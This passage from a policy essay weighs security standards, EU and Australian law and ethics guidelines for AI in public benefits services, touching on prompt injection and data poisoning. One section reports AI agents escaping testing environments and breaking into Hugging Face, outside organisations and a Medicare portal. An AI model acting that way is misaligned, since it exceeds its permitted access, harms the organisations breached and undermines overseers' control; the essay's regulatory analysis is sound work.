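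Developers and System Operators *shall* publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report a weakness. A welfare adviser who noticed that a strange letter made the assistant reveal someone else's details would then know whom to tell. Developers and System Operators *shall* also create, test and maintain plans for handling and recovering from incidents. If the model's supplier offers customers access through a programming interface, it *shall* also protect that interface from attacks, for example by limiting how fast a customer can send queries, which makes it slower to copy the model's behaviour.

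The supply-chain rules would probably change the agency's conduct most. If the agency wants a plug-in that reads scanned letters, but the small company selling it provides hardly any documentation, provision 5.2.3-2 still allows the purchase. As System Operator, the agency *shall* be able to justify the decision in writing, perhaps by showing that no other supplier offers such a plug-in. It *shall* also carry out a risk assessment, put compensating safeguards in place, and share the justification with End-users in an accessible form. Officials may choose more carefully if they know that claimants can read their reasons.

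The agency *shall* also rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use, rather than just trust the supplier's results. It *shall* investigate outside providers before working with them, but ensuring that those providers follow the standard themselves is only a *should*. This leniency is surprising because much of the case for a common list depends on buyers holding suppliers to it.

Developers *shall* release *cryptographic hashes* for any model components they pass to others. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a completely different string. If the agency downloaded a model for sorting letters, its staff could calculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that they had the file the Developer released, but not that the file was safe, because a backdoor might already have been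 there when the Developer calculated the hash. Hashes are also of little use to an agency that rents its model, since the files stay on the supplier's servers.

In provision 5.2.4-2, ETSI accepts that Developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Developers who train on public data *shall* therefore document where it came from, how they obtained it and how they used it, and they *should* note at least the source of each item and when they collected it. If researchers later announce that an attacker planted harmful text on a particular website, the Developer can check whether that text went into its model. These records won't prevent poisoning, but without them it would be very hard to tell which models were trained on the poisoned page.

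Developers *shall* keep a clear audit trail of how they designed the system and plan to maintain it, but they only *should* share it with the organisations that use their models, so the benefits agency may never see it. The UK government chose *should* because some Developers might find sharing complicated.

Developers *shall* run security tests on everything they release, and System Operators *shall* test the system before deploying it, with the Developers' support. ETSI sets no pass mark. One agency could try five hidden instructions on its assistant and another five thousand, and both would have tested it. The UK government's earlier draft had more detailed requirements, but some respondents found them too prescriptive. There was also no agreed international method for *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers.

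### Secure deployment, maintenance and end of life

When the assistant opens to the public, the agency *shall* tell claimants where and how it will use, access and store their data, including whether staff will read their conversations. It *shall* also explain the assistant's limitations and how it might fail. If an attack happens, Developers and System Operators *should* help the people affected, but are not required to. They *should* also document how they will help and agree this in contracts with End-users, which makes sense for a company buying software but not for someone claiming housing support.

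Developers *shall* supply security updates where possible, and they *shall* have a plan for cases where they can't. This second duty covers weaknesses that may have no patch, such as prompt injection. Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version and retest its security. The agency *shall* tell claimants about any model update before it happens.

System Operators are required to log what users and the system do ("shall"), but analysing those logs is only recommended ("should"). An agency could therefore meet the logging requirement and still not notice that its AI assistant had suddenly opened forty records in one conversation.

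When the agency eventually replaces the assistant, it *shall* involve its Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. These could include uploaded letters, old conversations and the system prompt. Staff would also want to shut down the account that the look-up tool used, because someone could use a forgotten account to steal case records.

### How an assessor would check

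An agency can work through all of this and announce that it meets the standard, but claimants and other buyers would have to take its word for it. ETSI's standard refers assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems. In January 2026, the British technology trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the document was still in development. No published version has turned up since. Without a shared method, two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same assistant.

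The permissions rule, provision 5.1.2-6, shows how much the assessment method matters. One assessor might ask only for a list of every system the assistant can reach, the reason for each connection and the risk assessment behind it. A more demanding assessor would also log in as one claimant and try to make the assistant fetch another claimant's record. Both would have checked the provision, but only the second would know whether the limit works.

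Another difficulty is that AI systems can change after an audit. In January, ETSI (2026) said that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for such systems. It published a separate specification for automated and continuing assessment, TS 104 008, which covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security. An agency that adopted this approach could run an automatic test every night to check that its assistant still can't open a stranger's file.

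### Who has adopted or required it

By 30 September 2026, European standards bodies had to publish or endorse the ETSI standard as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published the text a week later. Publication makes the standard official, but it does not oblige a benefits agency in either country to follow it. The Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation behind the standard.

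ETSI says the standard can help organisations meet the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, but this does not make it a legal requirement. In Britain, the code remains voluntary. According to techUK, DSIT is trying to raise awareness of the European Standard and get more of industry to adopt it. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have made the standard compulsory for AI in public services.

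Public agencies could act faster than lawmakers by requiring suppliers to meet the standard as a condition of a contract. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted the government to promote its code through procurement. Such requirements would help small public bodies in particular. A town council is unlikely to be able to negotiate special security terms with a large AI company, but it could benefit if big departments had already made the company meet the standard.

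### Could the minimum become a checklist?

Critics of minimum standards worry that organisations will aim to complete the paperwork rather than make their systems safe. The wording of ETSI's standard gives this concern some support. It requires agencies to keep an inventory, write plans and collect logs ("shall"), but only recommends that they read the logs, hire independent testers and watch for changes in the system's behaviour ("should"). A manager who wanted a certificate at the lowest cost could skip the recommended steps.

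The British government responded by avoiding prescriptive requirements. For example, it removed fixed time periods from the draft and dropped one provision to keep the code relevant as technology changed. This helps keep the code from going out of date but does little to prevent box-ticking. If anything, a vague requirement is easier to tick off than a precise one, because almost any effort can count as meeting it.

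Practical examples may help more. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) offers scenarios and possible solutions for the standard's provisions. One scenario is a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and schedules appointments, and a benefits agency could learn a good deal from it. However, the guide is only advice, and an agency can meet the standard without using it.

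The best defence of the standard is that many organisations currently do less. A small town council that worked through the 49 provisions mechanically would still learn what its chatbot connects to, whom to call in an emergency and how the public can report a weakness. Box-ticking is a bigger danger at a large department with a capable security team, where managers might treat the minimum as a target and refuse to pay for anything beyond it.

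A stricter standard would reduce that danger but cost more, and nobody seems to know how much. When the UK government asked organisations whether the baseline would affect them financially or otherwise, 62% of the 65 that answered said yes, but very few supplied data. The government believes that the harm from a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security, but it gave no estimate of either.

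In the meantime, an agency could write a few of ETSI's recommendations into its own contracts and policies as requirements. Reading the logs and retesting after every major update would be good ones to start with, because they might catch problems that appear after launch. Using independent testers would be another, because it would make it harder for the agency to rely on its own assessment of its work.

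## The case for making AI security a legal duty

The benefits agency does not have to write those recommendations into its contracts or adopt ETSI's standard. Supporters of a legal duty see this as the main defect of voluntary security, which protects claimants only if an organisation chooses to adopt it. The organisations that do so are probably the ones that already took security seriously.

People who distrust a private company's AI, such as a bank's chatbot, can often switch to a competitor, but a benefits claimant has only one agency to deal with. Even if she never uses its chatbot, the agency may use AI to sort her letters or assess her claim. A security failure, such as a leak of her medical history, would also harm her far more than the officials who bought the software. Supporters of a legal duty conclude that the state owes her enforceable protection.

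Supporters of a legal duty can also point out how often public bodies assess their own security. In Australia, 82% of the central government bodies in one set of figures assessed themselves as having an incident response plan, according to the Australian National Audit Office. When the auditors examined incident management at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the agency agreed to ten recommendations for improvement. This doesn't prove that the self-assessments were wrong, but governments are accepting a lot without checking it.

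Data protection rules in the EU and Britain already require organisations to secure personal data, which would cover a stolen case record. They would not obviously cover an altered guidance page that tells eligible people not to apply, because the page contains no personal data. The EU's AI Act goes further than these rules.

### When a benefits system counts as high-risk

The Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, most of which are listed by use in Annex III. One entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The reason given in Recital 58 is that people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. This reasoning is close to the argument about claimants who can't leave.

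A system that decides whether to cut a claimant's housing payment is therefore high-risk, but an assistant that only explains official guidance probably isn't. A listed system is also exempt if it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A program that sorts letters by subject might be exempt.

The high-risk rules classify a system by the effect of its decisions rather than the sensitivity of the data it can access. An assistant that makes no decisions but can open case records may therefore fall outside these rules, even though prompt injection could make it disclose those records.

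### The security duties in Article 15

The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the *provider* and the one that uses it the *deployer*. These terms roughly match ETSI's Developer and System Operator. An agency that builds its own system for deciding claims is both.

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

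- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model.

Most of the seven attacks described earlier fit on this list. Model poisoning covers the backdoor in a downloaded model, and confidentiality attacks would include model inversion and membership inference. The list does not name prompt injection, but a provider could hardly ignore it, because a hidden instruction in a landlord's letter is arguably an input designed to make the model err and certainly an outsider's attempt to change the output.

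A bigger difficulty is that the word "appropriate" is vague. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare how well the system resists attack. It also requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but not cybersecurity. An agency could learn that a system reads 97% of letters correctly without learning how many malicious letters its testers tried.

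*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares these provisions with machine learning research and finds shortcomings in them. It argues that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. For example, a system can misread a scan in the same way whether the scan was smudged by accident or altered on purpose, but the provider has to treat the first case as a fault and the second as an attack.

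Deployers have duties as well. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The law is stricter on monitoring than ETSI's standard, which mostly only recommends it.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Public bodies may be exempt, because each EU country decides to what extent they can be fined. In a country that exempts them, the claimant's protection would depend on inspections and orders to fix or withdraw a system.

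### The most capable models

The agency also depends on a rented model that it cannot inspect. Article 55 covers the providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models so capable that their failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

These providers must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. This helps the benefits agency indirectly, because thieves could use a stolen model to rehearse attacks on the assistant without the supplier noticing. But Article 55 does not guarantee that the model will resist prompt injection, which remains a problem for whoever builds the assistant.

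### Reporting incidents

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a *serious incident* to the national authority. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A leak of claimants' disability records would probably qualify, but a blocked attack would not.

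Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, "without undue delay". Neither duty guarantees that the claimant will hear about the incident. She would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which requires organisations to tell people about breaches likely to put them at high risk.

### How a standard can satisfy the law

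"Appropriate" is too vague to give engineers much guidance, so the EU leaves the detail to *harmonised standards*. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies draft a standard, consult on it and publish it. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*. This means authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

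A provider can prove compliance without following the standard, but this usually means more work and less certainty. ETSI's baseline standard does not give a provider a presumption of compliance. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the other two official European standards bodies, to write the standards for the AI Act.

CEN and CENELEC's draft security standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), was open for public comment from May until mid-July. Nothing suggests that it has reached a later stage since. According to CEN, it covers organisational and technical measures for high-risk AI systems throughout their life cycle. DIN, the German standards body, says it covers security specific to AI and not conventional cybersecurity. A provider that fully complied would therefore still need conventional safeguards, such as protection against someone using a caseworker's stolen password.

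To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on an exceptional procedure that lets a draft AI standard skip the final vote if it does well at the enquiry. The bodies would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the security standard takes this route, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

Even once the standard is finished, providers of benefits systems will mostly assess their own conformity, because the Act lets them use internal procedures without involving an outside body. They must document the result, and an authority can ask for the file later. The legal duty changes who can challenge an organisation's judgement, but the organisation still makes the initial assessment.

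### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers *products with digital elements*, which means most hardware and software sold in the EU, from doorbells to operating systems. Manufacturers must design their products securely and fix weaknesses during a support period. They must also report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

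Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act connects it to the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system is also a product with digital elements and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, its provider can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The provider must still address accuracy and robustness separately.

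If a company sold benefits agencies a packaged program that assesses claims, both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act would apply, and the company could use much of the same security work to comply with both. If an agency wrote the same program just for its own use, only the AI Act would apply, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products put on the market.

### Dates and powers

The EU changed the timetable just before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. In the table, the new dates for high-risk systems come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from the act as adopted.

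| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited weaknesses under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that decide on benefits |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
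| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts |

A system already in use on the starting date can stay outside the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the original Act set a deadline of 2 August 2030. An agency that launched a claims system in late 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before Article 15 applied, which is odd for a law justified partly by the vulnerability of people who depend on benefits.

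The European Commission is already using its powers over general-purpose models. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing, restrict its sale and fine its provider. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported requests, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission has also opened a tool for people and companies to report suspected breaches, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

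### Does the research exemption cover agents that escape?

The first hard case concerns tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

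Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Officially, it is still assessing the two companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal argument that both incidents fall outside the Commission's authority, and some lawyers think it is right. The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for those activities before release.

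The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The word "development" would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

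Another possible but less convincing answer is that the exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might include an agent breaking into a real company. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to operate outside the laboratory.

The argument from Article 55 seems better, at least for a model already on sale. It is much weaker for an unreleased model, because the definition may exclude the model before Article 55 can apply. Whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally is also disputed. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, finds several readings of the Act that would cover such use but calls the matter "an open question".

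The answer matters to public services even if they never run such tests. A broad exemption would leave the Commission with little power under this Act over a laboratory whose agent broke into a benefits database, while the agency that owned the database would still be accountable for its own security.

### Australia's planned law

In December 2025 the Australian government shelved a plan for ten mandatory AI "guardrails" (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*), but by July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was promising compulsory national standards, with a bill in early 2027. He said the aim was to build "confidence and trust in AI", according to Information Age. Some surveys find that people who expect good regulation are more positive about AI.

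An OpenAI agent's break-in at a Medicare data portal then strengthened the case for a law. In November, Albanese announced that developers of the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls from development to deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties.

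The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One suggestion is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). None of this is law yet. The review only asks officials to consider a reporting duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

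The November duties would fall on developers, so they would not require an Australian benefits agency to limit what its own assistant can open. According to Fraser (2026), the government has separately listed a framework for automated decisions by public bodies among its priorities. That framework may matter more to claimants than the November duties.

### Britain's reliance on guidance and purchasing

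Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI security code is voluntary, and the government influences suppliers mainly through its own spending. Since 2014, central government has required suppliers to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, or show equivalent protection, for contracts that involve handling citizens' personal information. The certificate covers five basics: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection.

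A department can change its security terms at the next purchase without waiting for Parliament, and a supplier that wants the contract has to comply. The five required controls would also stop many ordinary break-ins, but a supplier could meet all of them and still sell an AI assistant that follows instructions hidden in a letter. Departments would have to add requirements for AI, perhaps by borrowing ETSI's.

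Purchasing rules also leave enforcement to the buyer. If a supplier breaks its promises, the department can demand repairs, claim damages or end the contract. But it may do nothing if replacing the supplier would interrupt payments or embarrass the minister who chose it. The claimant usually can't enforce the contract because they did not sign it.

### Cost, delay and laws that age

Compliance requires money and, often more importantly, the time of scarce specialists. The Australian blog geomastery opposes new security mandates for small operators of essential services, arguing that a mandate "transfers cost to those least able to bear it". It cites a government review which conceded that compliance reporting takes security staff away from improving defences and responding to incidents. This would be a serious problem for a town council with two IT staff.

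Supporters can reply that weak security also causes harm, and that without a duty much of that harm falls on claimants who have no say in the budget. The AI Act also places the main design duties on the provider, so a company selling one system to 200 councils would do most of the work once. This is a good answer for councils that buy their systems, but councils that build their own would probably need money or shared services from the government along with the duty.

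Regulators also need specialists. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the office's enforcement powers began. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of Australia's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Unless a government can find these specialists, a legal duty may amount to another self-assessment, with fines that are never imposed.

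The complaint about delay is hard to dispute. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its security duties for benefits systems will start more than three years later, after a 16-month postponement. By contrast, ETSI and the British government went from joint guidelines to a European Standard in about two years. Supporters can argue that a fixed date lets agencies plan their budgets and encourages suppliers to prepare early. But the EU has already moved the date once, which gives suppliers some reason to wait in case it moves again.

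Attacks also change faster than legislation. One sign of this is that Article 15's list omits prompt injection. Guidance is easier to update. When Australia's government expected advanced AI to speed up attacks, it issued an advisory telling agencies to fix basic weaknesses first, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported.

The usual reply is that the law should set the required result and leave the methods to standards. Albanese said his government did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality", according to Capital Brief, and wanted the flexibility to keep pace with change. The AI Act takes much the same approach. Its list of attacks is not exhaustive, and the European Commission considers its definitions broad enough to cover AI agents, although the term does not appear in them.

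A broadly worded law has the same problem as NIST's framework, but a regulator or court can overrule the agency's reading of it. If the agency let a system for deciding claims open every record in the region, they could rule that this was not appropriate, and other agencies would then know how the law applied to them.

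## The case that trust depends on ethics, with security as one part

A court could protect people's privacy by stopping an agency's claims system from opening every record in the region, but this wouldn't help a claimant whose housing payment the system had wrongly cut. People who put ethics first want government AI to be secure, but they think a claimant should trust it only if it also treats her fairly, someone is accountable for its mistakes, and she can challenge its decisions.

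They argue mainly that security serves whoever owns the system. It stops outsiders and careless staff from making the system do something the owner doesn't want, but it also protects the system when the owner wants the wrong thing. If an agency built a model that singled out foreigners for fraud checks, excellent security would only ensure that nobody interfered with it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

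Something close to this happened in the Netherlands. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Nationality was one of the risk factors. The scores helped determine which parents a civil servant would check more closely.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. Parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks or other action, as NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported. The tax office also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

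Between 2004 and 2019, the checks led the tax office to stop parents' benefits and order them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some parents lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected families. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the authority wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters.

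None of this required an attacker. The model's integrity, in the security sense, could have been perfect, because it scored parents as its owner intended. Confidentiality is more doubtful, because officials passed parents' details between departments, and a parliamentary inquiry found that sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores made the harm worse. Tighter access limits might have stopped a false accusation from following a parent to other departments, but the accusation itself would have remained.

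*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, also makes it hard to put all the blame on the model. Parliament had passed laws that treated mistakes as fraud. Officials had justified some of their work by the money they expected to recover, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where none existed. An unbiased model would have spread the same ruinous demands more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that a secure system can be part of an injustice, but weaker evidence that better AI ethics would have prevented this one.

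The courts failed as well. An earlier parliamentary committee found that parents had been powerless to fight back and that even judges had a role in the affair, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The 2024 inquiry concluded that the administrative courts knew about the devastating results and ignored them. Parents could go to court, so an appeal route is not enough unless someone on it is willing and able to reverse the decision.

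The inquiry's recommendations included a right to personal contact with the government, easier access to legal aid, more money for the data protection authority and legal accountability for discrimination by the state. None of these is a security control. The inquiry also warned that the underlying patterns were still in place. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

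The 2024 Dutch News article includes the quotation "A government that does not see people loses trust". This is a plausible judgement about trust in government, but it is weak evidence about trust in AI, since many of the parents probably never knew that a model had scored them.

### Security in four sets of ethical guidelines

The main ethical guidelines for AI all treat security as one requirement among several. An expert group set up by the European Commission produced the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, set out its AI Principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024). UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management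 Framework, lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| Guidelines | Structure | Wording on security |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Seven requirements | AI systems "need to be resilient and secure" |
| OECD | Five principles | AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" |
| UNESCO | Ten principles | "vulnerabilities to attack (security risks) should be avoided" |
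| NIST | Seven characteristics | Secure systems can "maintain confidentiality, integrity, and availability" |

The European guidelines place security under "technical robustness and safety" rather than making it a separate requirement. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, explains in its data protection guidance that the expert group divided this requirement into four parts: resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliability. UNESCO covers safety and security together in one short paragraph. NIST is more technical and refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework.

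NIST also makes the most direct case for ethics, listing "highly secure but unfair systems" among those it considers undesirable, along with secure but inaccurate ones. It adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so an agency can't make up for an unfair model by encrypting it well.

The four documents show that the experts and governments that wrote them don't consider security alone enough, but they don't show what claimants care about. There is some evidence that fairness worries claimants about as much as data protection. In a 2025 survey across OECD countries, 35% of people were confident that government AI would treat people fairly and 32% that it would protect personal information, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026).

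Governments can also change what is on the list. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, according to a note now at the top of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The instruction directly affects the framework's account of fairness, which includes "concerns for equality and equity". NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor for public comment in December 2026. NIST has received no similar instruction to remove encryption, and an agency that wants its commitment to fairness to outlast an election may need to put it in law.

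### Which security controls support ethical principles?

An agency that has done its security work has already done part of its ethical work. These are four of the closest links, using the benefits assistant as the example:

| Ethical principle | Security control | What it does for the claimant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Access limits | The assistant can open only her record | Whether the agency should hold all that information about her |
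| Accountability | Logs | Staff can trace who or what changed her rent figure | Whether anyone accepts responsibility and puts it right |
| Human oversight | Approval of actions | A caseworker must confirm a change before it takes effect | Whether the caseworker has the time and authority to say no |
| Transparency | Notice of incidents | She learns that someone has stolen her data | Why the agency turned down her claim on an ordinary day |

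The last column shows why supporters of the ethical view don't think good security is enough. For example, a caseworker who has to approve 300 changes a day will probably approve nearly all of them. The control would work as designed, and the log would show a human decision every time, but nobody would really have overseen the changes.

Fairness has no real counterpart in security standards. The British government left bias out of its security code, and ETSI's standard follows that code. An agency could list the Dutch model in its inventory, restrict who could use it, test it against attackers and log every score without asking whether nationality should be a risk factor. Some security work, such as recording where the training data came from, could help someone who did ask. Those records might show that past investigators had mostly checked foreigners, which would make foreigners look riskier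 to a model trained on their findings. But security standards don't require anyone to look for this.

ETSI's standard also lacks a right to appeal. Its closest provision is vulnerability disclosure, which a claimant could use to report that the assistant had shown her a stranger's file, but not to get her housing payment back.

UNESCO says people should know when AI has informed a decision about them. They should be able to get the reasons if it affects their rights, and to appeal to a named member of staff who can review and correct it. For the claimant with the rent rise, this might mean a letter that gives the rent figure the system used, the document it came from and the caseworker to contact. If the model had misread £850 as £350, she could quickly spot the mistake. Under the OECD principles, people harmed by an AI system should likewise get enough information to challenge its output.

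Security also doesn't ensure that everyone can use a system. NIST points out that a system whose predictions are balanced between groups may still be inaccessible to disabled people or those without good internet access. Security specialists worry about availability, but a service that is always running is still useless to a blind claimant whose screen reader can't read it.

### Openness and secret defences

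Security and ethics sometimes conflict. To challenge a system, claimants need to know how it works, but attackers can use the same information. UNESCO accepts that transparency may have to be balanced against security and privacy, but does not say how.

The agency can decide what to disclose by asking what an attacker could do with each piece of information. If it published the exact phrases its filters look for, someone could write a malicious letter that avoided them, so it has good reason to keep those secret. But it could safely announce that its database rejects requests for anyone else's record, because knowing the rule doesn't help anyone get around it.

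The same test works for fraud models. If the agency published that it checks every claim above a certain amount, dishonest people would be encouraged to claim slightly less. Disclosing that it uses nationality to choose which claims to check would help them very little, because people can't easily change their nationality, so keeping that factor secret would mainly protect the agency from complaints.

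The agency could therefore publish the system's purpose, the types of data it uses, its error rates for different groups and how to appeal. It could show the rest to an independent auditor or a court. This is a compromise, because claimants still have to trust the auditor, but it is much better than letting the agency alone decide what to hide.

### Logs and privacy

Accountability requires records. If the assistant tells a claimant that she doesn't have to report her rent increase and the agency later accuses her of concealing it, the log of that conversation may be her best defence. But the longer the agency keeps its logs, the more private information a thief could steal.

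The agency can reduce the problem by keeping different records for different lengths of time. It might keep a bare list of tool calls for several years, showing which account opened which record and when, but delete the full conversations as soon as any legal minimum period has passed. It could freeze the relevant conversation whenever someone appeals, and let claimants download their own copies. Very few staff should be able to read the conversations, and the system should log each time they do.

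Checking for discrimination creates a harder version of this conflict. The human rights institute could show that the Dutch checks fell more heavily on parents of foreign descent only because data on descent existed. An agency that refused to hold such data would protect people's privacy in one way, but might never find out that its model was discriminating. One solution is for a separate body, such as a national statistics office, to hold the sensitive data and run the comparison. The agency would get the results for each group, but its caseworkers and models would have no access to the data on individuals.

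### Identity checks and access

The assistant has to verify a person's identity before showing them a case record. A strict check might require a passport, a smartphone and a scan of the claimant's face. This would keep out most thieves, but it would also keep out people who often need benefits most, such as a woman who fled her home without her documents or an elderly man who has never owned a smartphone.

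The agency could match the strength of the identity check to the possible harm. Anyone should be able to ask a general question about housing support without logging in. Seeing a case record would require a login, and changing the bank account for payments would require a stronger check. People who couldn't pass an online check could visit an office or authorise a relative or welfare adviser to help them, with access only to what the helper needs. The Dutch inquiry's proposed right to personal contact would guarantee this kind of alternative.

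Thieves will look for the weakest route, so the alternatives need protection as well. For example, the agency could contact a claimant through her old phone number or address before paying into a new account. It should be able to make an emergency payment during these checks, because a week's delay that would only annoy a company could leave a claimant unable to buy food. Some fraud would still get through. Security tests can't settle how much fraud to accept to keep vulnerable people in the system, because that is a question about values. NIST takes a similar view of trade-offs in general, and wants organisations to resolve them openly and be able to justify the result.

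### Is security really just one part?

Security specialists could reply that all the other parts depend on security. A fairness test no longer shows that a model is fair if an attacker can alter the model after the agency has tested it, and logs that staff can edit are poor evidence in an appeal. NIST's diagram of trustworthy AI has validity and reliability as the base, accountability relating to everything else, and security among the characteristics in between, but there is a decent case for moving security to the base.

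This is a good reason not to neglect security, but it doesn't make security sufficient for trust. In the Dutch scandal, the tax authority's own staff did most of the damage, using access their employer had given them.

Another objection is that fairness is much harder to check than security. An assessor can test access controls by trying to open another user's file, and the attempt either succeeds or fails. Fairness often has no such test, because people disagree about what it means.

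Suppose an agency has 1,000 claimants born abroad, 100 of whom made errors on their forms, and 1,000 born in the country, 50 of whom did. It has enough staff for 150 checks. A perfect model would pick exactly the people with errors, so claimants born abroad would be twice as likely to be checked. If the agency instead treated the groups equally and checked 75 people in each, it would miss 25 errors among those born abroad and check 25 people in the other group who had made none. Both policies have reasonable defenders. A third option may be better, such as rewriting the form if people make errors because it is hard to understand in a second language.

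A gap in how often two groups face checks doesn't by itself prove that a model is unfair. The Dutch case is clearer because nationality itself counted against people and the penalties were far out of proportion to the mistakes. Ethical principles are good for identifying cases like this, but they give much less guidance when every option is unfair to somebody. An agency can then do little more than choose openly, give its reasons and let people appeal.

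### Trust and trustworthiness

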